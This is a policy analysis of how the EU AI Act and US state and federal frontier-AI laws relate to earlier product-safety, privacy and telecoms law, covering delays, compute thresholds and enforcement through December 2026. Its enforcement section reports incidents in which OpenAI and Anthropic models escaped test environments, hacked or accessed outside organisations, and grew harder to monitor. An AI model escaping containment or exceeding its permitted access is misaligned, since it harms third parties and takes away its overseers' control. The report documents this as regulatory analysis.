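| After sale | The manufacturer monitors performance and reports serious incidents; authorities can order a withdrawal | Monitoring of the AI, and reports of incidents that breach fundamental rights |

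The manufacturer can therefore deal with both laws in one procedure. Under the Omnibus, a notified body that already assesses medical devices may also check the AI requirements if authorities have reviewed its competence, but it must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The laws fit together partly because both derive from the New Legislative Framework. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* attributes several features of the medical device rules to that framework, including their emphasis on software and on surveillance after sale.

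The EU went further for machinery. The Omnibus exempts machines from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. This is an unusually strong case of inheritance, since the AI rules are becoming part of an established sector law. Negotiators missed their late April 2026 target for agreeing on the Omnibus because they disagreed about the list of product laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

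### What came from data protection law

The AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders resembles that of the GDPR, which applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The AI Act covers foreign companies if their system's output is used in the EU. An American firm that ranks job applicants for a French employer could fall under it even if the software runs only on American servers. Product law also binds foreign manufacturers, but normally only when someone puts their product on the EU market.

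The AI Act also resembles the GDPR in tying fines to turnover. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties, and up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices. Most product laws leave the size of penalties to national governments. However, EU competition law allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover long before the GDPR, so the idea did not originate in data protection law.

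The GDPR requires an impact assessment before data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public authorities that use high-risk systems, and from companies that use them to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Graux and colleagues found that the two assessments often apply to the same system but differ in scope, supervision and procedure. The Omnibus now lets an organisation reuse the relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

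These borrowings matter most to foreign companies and to organisations that use AI. They barely affect the process a developer follows to put a system on the market, which comes from product law.

### Why the EU acted

Similar wording can show where the EU found its rules, but it can't explain why the EU wanted to regulate AI. Justo-Hanani (2022) studied that question in *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* using process tracing, which reconstructs the sequence of decisions and checks whether the steps each theory predicts occurred. The study covers the reform from 2017 onwards.

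Justo-Hanani tested three explanations for the reform: global economic competition, which gave the EU a reason to shape the market before its rivals did; institutional structure, meaning the EU's existing powers, bodies and procedures; and the preferences of actors within Europe, such as governments and companies. All three helped explain the reform. Institutional structure was necessary but not sufficient.

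That finding supports a modest version of regulatory inheritance. Existing institutions gave the Commission a model to follow and the power to propose a law, but competition and domestic politics helped determine whether it would use them. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the form of an EU law on AI but been wrong about whether it would exist by 2024.

A single case is weak evidence that anything was "necessary", because there is no otherwise similar body without the EU's institutions to compare it with. The study also appeared two years before the final law, so it cannot explain the last compromises made before the law was finalized.

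### Rights or stability

Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a view close to Anu Bradford's in the dispute over the Act's origins, describing the EU's approach to AI as precautionary, driven by ethics, and in line with its long-standing emphasis on fundamental rights.

The list of sensitive uses is the best evidence for this view. A system that rejects job applicants or marks exams is unlikely to injure anyone, so lawmakers concerned only with physical safety would have had no reason to cover it. The Act also names 17 fundamental rights that AI could affect.

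Mei and Sag disagree, arguing from European history that the rights mostly serve stability. They say Europe has spent centuries managing conflict among fragmented powers, and that the EU exists largely to prevent conflict between states, integrate their economies and keep society cohesive.

The rights each law gives individuals are one way to compare the two accounts. Under the GDPR, people can see, correct and sometimes erase their data, and can sue for compensation. The AI Act lets them complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions, but it creates no right to compensation. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include these two rights or the fundamental rights impact assessment. Negotiators added all three, with strong support from Parliament.

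The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights fills only part of this gap. Lewis and colleagues note that the EU's top court lets people rely directly on the Charter's ban on discrimination, but not on workers' right to information and consultation. The court has not settled whether people can rely directly on most of the other rights the Act names.

The Act's stated purpose, in the opening recital of the text published by the Council of the EU, is to improve the internal market. This is weak evidence for the stability view, because the EU based the law mainly on its treaty power over the internal market, so the drafters had to give this purpose whatever their motives were.

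Mei and Sag's stability theory better explains how the high-risk rules work, since companies bear most of the duties and authorities enforce them. The rights tradition better explains why hiring and education are on the high-risk list. The stability theory is also hard to test, because almost any regulation reduces some risk or protects some institution. For forecasting, the New Legislative Framework is more useful than either theory because it supports specific predictions about procedure.

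### Why the standards were late

The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Their committees work by consensus, and smaller companies and campaign groups struggle to take part. The Commission had sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committees began without a final text. International AI standards were of limited help because, as Lewis and colleagues explain, the bodies that write them avoid addressing legal compliance and cover ethics and fundamental rights only in reports that set no requirements.

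The Act could in principle have applied without standards, but companies would have had to work out for themselves how to prove, for example, that human oversight was adequate. Some would also have had to send their products to a notified body instead of assessing them themselves. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by following standards, the AI Act allows this only if they also follow standards, or specifications from the Commission, for all the AI requirements. Meanwhile, many governments were late in setting up the authorities that supervise the system.

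In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The new dates were final deadlines, and the duties would have started earlier if standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
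|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk AI system that is on the market before the new duties apply to it can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The Medical Device Regulation treated older devices similarly, as long as their design and purpose did not change significantly.

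The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Politics probably mattered too. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for the EU to suspend the high-risk rules. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, wanted to stop the law or change it substantially. Late standards also do not explain why the Omnibus weakened companies' duty to train staff in AI and simplified paperwork for medium-sized firms. But the Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

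Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argued in 2025 that the EU would not undo the Act, because the people who had negotiated such a complicated law would have to admit a mistake. It noted that earlier simplification packages had extended deadlines and reduced reporting without reopening the substance. Most of the 2026 changes to the high-risk rules followed the same pattern, and path dependence protected the law's structure much more than its timetable.

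### Delays to older product laws

Several older EU product laws ran into similar trouble. The first harmonised standard under the 1988 directive on construction products, for cement, appeared only in 2000. A 2011 regulation replaced the directive, but a Commission evaluation in 2019 found that the regulation was also performing poorly. Another law has since replaced that regulation, and the Council of the EU's text of the new law lists the development of standards and market surveillance among the regulation's failures.

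The Medical Device Regulation is an even closer parallel. Legislators adopted it in 2017 and gave companies three years to prepare. In December 2019 they gave some low-risk devices another four years, and in April 2020 they postponed the general start date by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 they extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, largely because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time.

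Radio equipment law is the closest match on standards. New cybersecurity requirements for connected devices were due to apply in August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year because the standards were not ready. A forecaster in 2020 could not have known about this delay or the 2023 extension, but both show that delays like the AI Act's are not unique to AI.

Other laws started on time. The GDPR, which did not depend on harmonised standards or notified bodies, applied in May 2018. Eight revised product directives, for products such as lifts and low-voltage equipment, took effect together in April 2016. They mostly continued older requirements, for which standards and testing bodies already existed.

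These few well-known examples cannot give a base rate for delays, but they suggest that the risk is highest when a law covers new ground and relies on standards or testing capacity that does not yet exist. The AI Act met both conditions. By the end of 2020, the construction and medical device cases were already reason to seriously doubt any start date for such a law, though not enough to predict the exact delay.

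### Scoring the high-risk rules

| Feature | Prediction from product law | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute | Statute | 1 |
| Target | Products and uses | AI in products and listed uses | 1 |
| Timing | Before sale | Before sale, once the duties apply | 1 |
| Who decides | National authorities | National authorities, with the Commission's AI Office responsible for some systems | ½ |
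| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Product-safety law scores 4½ out of 5 as a predictor of the high-risk rules. Legal form and power to stop are weak evidence of which earlier law shaped the rules, because data protection law also predicted them. The main evidence for product-safety law comes from target and timing.

The score for target is slightly generous, because product law predicted that the rules would apply to particular uses but not that the list would extend to hiring and education. The score for timing concerns the stage at which a developer must comply, which the delay did not change. Still, anyone who expected companies to be carrying out these checks by the end of 2026 would have been wrong, and authorities cannot yet withdraw a system for failing the high-risk requirements.

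"Who decides" loses half a point because the Omnibus makes the AI Office the only enforcer for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. The office is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee medical devices and other regulated products, along with most uses of AI in policing, border control and finance. Product law did not predict this centralisation, but the office's powers come from it. They include the powers to withdraw and recall products that a 2019 regulation gave to national market surveillance authorities.

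## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to finished systems, such as a hiring tool or a scanner that uses AI. They barely affect a company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it for others to build on. A separate part of the Act covers these companies as providers of general-purpose models, the EU's legal term for AI models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A forecaster relying on product-safety law in 2020 would have expected the EU to regulate the products built on a model but not the model itself.

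### A law organised by purpose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal matched that prediction. It sorted most AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use a developer describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software sold for ranking job applicants would have been high-risk, while similar software sold for ranking holiday photos would not.

Older product laws work in much the same way, which suits ordinary components. A factory may sell the same electric motor to a toymaker and a drill maker. The toymaker is responsible for the toy's safety, which is reasonable because it can test the motor or buy a different one.

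A large language model has no single purpose, and the companies that build on it cannot easily inspect it. OpenAI had been selling access to one such model, GPT-3, since 2020. If a small firm had used GPT-3 in a tool for ranking job applicants, the draft AI Act would have made that firm responsible for meeting every requirement on high-risk systems, including those on the quality of training data that only OpenAI had seen. The draft would have placed no binding duties on OpenAI. A recital, an explanatory passage without legal force of its own, said only that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with the companies that use them.

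### How models entered the Act

Governments started working on this gap before ChatGPT appeared. In May 2022 France, then chairing the ministers' negotiations in the Council of the EU, proposed duties for general-purpose AI. The position the Council agreed on 6 December 2022 would have extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out the details. Developers could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The Council was still trying to fit the new technology into the old framework, which regulated AI by its purpose.

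OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. Its rapid adoption surprised European policymakers and led them to change the Act significantly, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", regardless of what anyone used the models for. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, test and document their models, and register them in an EU database.

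In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, as the Commission's original draft did, and not the technology itself.

They also had companies to protect, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Chun and colleagues note that President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, a year before Mistral existed, which suggests that this interest mattered more to France than legal tradition did. The evidence is not conclusive, because France was chairing the Council when it made the proposal, and the chair acts partly as a broker.

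Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties for models, while the three governments got a code of practice as the main way to comply and lighter duties for most models and for open-source developers. Because the Act kept its rules for particular uses alongside the new ones, it now has what Chun and colleagues call a parallel governance track.

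The shock of ChatGPT therefore explains the timing and the switch from regulating uses to regulating models better than earlier technology rules do. Those earlier rules do explain the Council's first attempt and the arguments against the switch.

### Two levels of duties

Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

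The Act uses that term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

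Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Developers can estimate the compute used to train a language model as about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) processed during training. The factor of six is used because, for each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations as the model makes a prediction and four more as the training software corrects it. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, this gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

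| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed to have systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would cross the line in about 29 days.

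DeepSeek-V3 shows the weakness of this measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, and it matched leading American models on many tests with about a third of the threshold compute. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold.

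According to Chun and colleagues, the number was reportedly a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, the figures that Parliament and the Commission had wanted. The higher figure was also the main reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which the White House had published less than six weeks before the deal. This match makes an American source for the idea at least as plausible as a European one, though it does not prove that the EU copied the order.

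### The code of practice

The code explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, nearly 1,000 participants commented, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires developers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and to test their models against it. They must also send a report on each new model, by the time of its release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

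OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is formally voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the AI Office that it meets its duties in some other way. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the choice in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as signing or complying with the three chapters by other means.

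The EU's rules for general-purpose models clearly borrow from product-safety law, with a code of practice in place of harmonised standards. Developers may use the code to show compliance until such standards exist, but only the standards will give them a presumption of conformity.

The code of practice came out ten weeks after its deadline, but the duties started on time, on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, even though the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Delays to product standards therefore did not predict the timing of the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers.

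### Telecoms and platform law as ancestors

Extra duties apply to the most powerful models, and a central body supervises them. Product-safety law does not explain these features, but two other bodies of EU law have similar ones.

Telecoms law has put extra duties on the strongest companies since the 1990s, when former state monopolies still owned most of the networks. A 1997 directive presumed that a company had "significant market power" if its share of a market exceeded 25%. Companies with this status had to let rivals connect to their networks on fair terms. Regulators could withhold the status from a company above 25% or give it to one below, much as the Commission can now do with AI models. In 2002 the EU dropped the presumption and told regulators to analyse each market in full.

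The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

| | Telecoms law | DSA | AI Act's rules for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for extra duties | Significant market power | 45 million monthly users | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
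| Extra duties | Access for rivals, equal treatment, price controls | Yearly risk assessments, risk reduction, outside audits | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Supervisor | National regulators, with review by the Commission | The Commission, for the systemic-risk duties | The Commission, through the AI Office |

The DSA is the closer match. Like the AI Act, it uses the term "systemic risk", requires companies to assess and reduce such risks, and provides for central supervision. The same department of the Commission enforces the DSA and houses the AI Office. The AI Act also lets the Commission consider how many people and businesses use a model when deciding whether to designate it.

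The rules resemble telecoms law mostly in form. Telecoms law places duties on firms with market power in order to help their rivals and so spread economic power. According to CERRE, the AI Act instead asserts state control in a field where private power is concentrated, and leaves dispersing that power to competition law and the Digital Markets Act.

The enforcement procedure also draws on competition law. Since 2003, the Commission has been able to ask companies for information in competition cases either by "simple request" or by formal decision, with fines for failing to comply with the decision. Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information" when it first used its powers over models. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 gives companies the right to see the case file and to answer preliminary findings before any fine, according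 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Companies in competition investigations have long had the same rights. As in competition cases, a developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

### Whether a late-found ancestor counts as prediction

Telecoms law counts as an earlier regime, so a forecaster could have used it in 2020. Applying all of it, the forecaster would have predicted that national regulators would identify the AI companies with the most market power and make them give rivals access to their models. The AI Act requires neither. The parallel depends on keeping telecoms law's two levels of duties and ignoring the rest, which only someone who already knew the AI Act would have known to do.

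The DSA came too late for the test, but the Commission published its draft on 15 December 2020, just before the cut-off, so a very attentive reader could have seen the user threshold and the systemic-risk duties in time. The draft did not yet make the Commission the only supervisor of those duties, and it did not suggest applying them to AI models, which few members of the public used at the time. The Commission did not make that connection in its AI proposal either, although it wrote both drafts within about four months.

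Extra duties above a size threshold are also common in EU law. Since 2014, for example, the European Central Bank has directly supervised banks with assets above €30 billion, while national authorities supervise most smaller ones. This banking rule resembles the AI Act at least as closely as telecoms law does, though it has nothing to do with digital technology. With so many possible precedents, finding one that resembles the Act is weak evidence that earlier technology rules predicted it.

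A forecaster could still have used these laws to predict that if the EU regulated an industry with a few very large firms, it would probably give them extra duties. They could also have predicted that if the Commission enforced a law directly, it would follow its competition procedures. Both predictions would have been right about AI, but neither would have helped predict whether the EU would regulate models at all, which was the harder question in 2020.

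The second prediction also helps estimate how long AI cases will take. The Commission opened its competition case about Google's shopping service in 2010 and imposed a fine in 2017. It issued its first fine under the DSA, against X, in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings. Two cases are too few to establish a typical duration, but they suggest that a large fine is unlikely within a few months of an AI case opening.

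### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had a fairly small staff when it gained its powers. Before August, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office and can warn it about systemic risks.

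The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers for breaking the main rules or giving misleading answers, within the same limits as for the high-risk duties. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the developer before issuing any order.

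The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked some of the most advanced developers to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. It also sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright, many of them because they had not published the required summary of training data, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

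Two incidents then became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

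Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models, according to the European Commission.

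By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or announced a fine or an order against any model. Bloomberg had reported that it was preparing to open proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal obstacle comes from product-safety law. Product rules generally apply once a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act likewise excludes research and testing before that point. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The gap does little harm for most products. A prototype car on a private track, for example, rarely endangers people in another country, but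 an AI model can cause damage far outside the laboratory before anyone sells it.

The Commission has two plausible replies. The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the companies could answer that they never meant their tests to leave a closed environment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument.

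In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers report, including how much compute they used. If the Commission cannot check that figure, it has to trust companies to say which models cross the threshold for those duties.

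### Scoring the rules for general-purpose models

| Feature | Prediction from product law | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute | Statute, with details in a code of practice | 1 |
| Target | Products and uses | Models | 0 |
| Timing | Before sale | Duties to meet by release, without an outside check | 1 |
| Who decides | National authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office | 0 |
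| Power to stop | Yes | Yes, but never used | 1 |

Product-safety law scores 3 out of 5 here, compared with 4½ for the high-risk rules. The timing score should arguably be lower, because developers do not have to complete a conformity assessment before release. But most of the listed high-risk uses do not need an outside check either, so a lower score would be hard to reconcile with the full point the high-risk rules received for timing.

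The power to stop a model is the one that most clearly comes from product law, which also uses the words "withdraw" and "recall". It may work less well for models than for physical products, because although a company can cut off European access to a model that runs on its own servers, nobody can recall an open-source model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The EU's law on genetically modified organisms would have scored higher, at 4½, because it targets a technique and gives the Commission a share in decisions. But a forecaster using it would also have predicted that every model would need authorisation before release. The AI Act does not require this, and the five features do not measure it. In 2020 the Commission was pointing to product-safety law, so a forecaster had little reason to prefer the law on modified organisms.

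## US state and federal legislation on frontier AI

Most frontier developers are American, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the models they build. A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted this from American law on privacy, telecoms and product safety. The same body of law suggested that existing agencies would deal with AI in their own sectors, courts would hear lawsuits after harm had occurred, and large states would pass their own laws to fill the gap.

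### Where the prediction comes from

Congress regulates privacy one sector at a time. It passed laws on credit reports in 1970, health records in 1996, children's data online in 1998 and bank customers' data in 1999. For most other companies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it usually acts after a company has broken a promise to its customers. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a general law on online privacy. Twenty years later Congress had still not passed one, mainly because the parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies.

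In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people about data breaches, and in 2003 the first to require commercial websites to post a privacy policy. Its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 let residents see and delete their data and stop companies from selling it. Legislators passed the act in about a week so that a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, would withdraw a ballot measure on the same subject.

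Internet law supported a different prediction, that Congress would step in early and protect a young industry from the states. Section 230, passed as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

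A later telecoms dispute showed how hard it is to block state rules without Congress. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017 and told states not to write their own. California enacted its own in 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state rules, ruling that an agency with no authority to regulate a field cannot stop states from regulating it.

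Congress created different agencies to regulate the safety of different products. Medicines and airliners need federal approval before sale, carmakers certify their own cars, and most household goods need no approval. Injured customers can sue the manufacturer under state law. No agency was responsible for general-purpose AI models, so these rules gave reason to expect that the models would be governed mainly through lawsuits.

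Privacy was the best guide of the three in 2020. Congress had passed its main internet laws in the 1990s, when the industry was small and popular, and by 2020 politicians in both parties were attacking Section 230. The privacy dispute was recent, involved many of the same companies and was still unresolved.

Some of the prediction came true without any law on frontier AI. In May 2025, a narrow federal law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

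### California and New York

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, went well beyond the prediction. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have asked a court to block a dangerous model. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should handle such risks.

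Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument about the AI Act a year earlier. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report put more weight on transparency.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

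New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewritten law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

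| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the most duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
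| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |

California's training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is above the EU's threshold but below California's. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

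SB 53 works much like California's 2003 law on privacy policies. Both make a company publish its own rules and let the state take action if the company breaks them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 also shares a weakness with privacy law, since a company can comply by promising little.

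The decision to regulate models has more recent sources. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the idea of a safety framework comes from policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have written for themselves since 2023. Neither existed in 2020, and a forecaster relying on earlier American law would have expected rules on uses of AI, because privacy law applies to kinds of data and kinds of companies, and product law applies to finished products.

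### How fast the state laws spread

Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, by October 2026. Like the laws in California and New York, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI.

| Subject | California's law | Next state | States about a year after California | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | 2002 | 2005 | 1 | All 50 by 2018 |
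| General privacy | June 2018 | Virginia, March 2021 | 1 | 19 by the end of 2024 |
| Frontier AI | September 2025 | New York, December 2025 | 3 | Not yet known |

The frontier laws spread faster at first than either of the privacy laws, but the comparison overstates how quickly they spread because the two states were working on the problem at the same time. New York's legislature had passed its bill before California enacted SB 53, and New York then borrowed California's wording. This is one clear case of copying, but it provides little evidence about whether New York would have acted alone.

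There are two reasons to expect the spread to slow. First, Democrats controlled all three state governments, whereas the privacy laws also appealed to Republican states such as Utah and Texas. Second, a privacy law gives rights only to residents of the state that passes it, so every state has a reason to pass one, but people in Ohio can read a safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy California. Other states therefore gain less by imposing the same duty, though they might still want fines or incident reports of their own.

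A shock could change that. Few states copied California's data breach law until 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals. California itself was considering stronger AI rules after the incidents of summer 2026. In November it published recommendations for state-set safety standards and emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations would restore some of what Newsom had vetoed, but they were not yet law.

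### Attempts to block state laws

The prediction based on internet law had its best chance of coming true in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision resembled the ban on internet taxes, but it was longer and covered a far wider range of laws. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

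President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband grants from states that had them. He also directed the FCC and the FTC to consider rules or policies that would override state laws.

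An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Federal agencies need authority from Congress to do so, as the FCC learned over net neutrality, and courts decide whether a state law is invalid. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. A forecaster who knew the net neutrality case could have predicted both the federal lawsuits the order called for and its limited power over the states.

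The order also directed officials to draft a proposal for Congress, the only body that can preempt these laws with any certainty. Every major bill since then has had to address preemption.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026, days after Trump ordered voluntary reviews of new models. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while leaving states free to regulate how models are used, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

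The sponsors said they had older laws in mind. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, compares the draft with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the Clean Air Act, under which federal and state officials share enforcement. The comparison with the Clean Air Act is selective, because that law also lets states set stricter limits for factories and lets California, with federal permission, set stricter standards for cars. The draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules but would not have let states set stricter ones.

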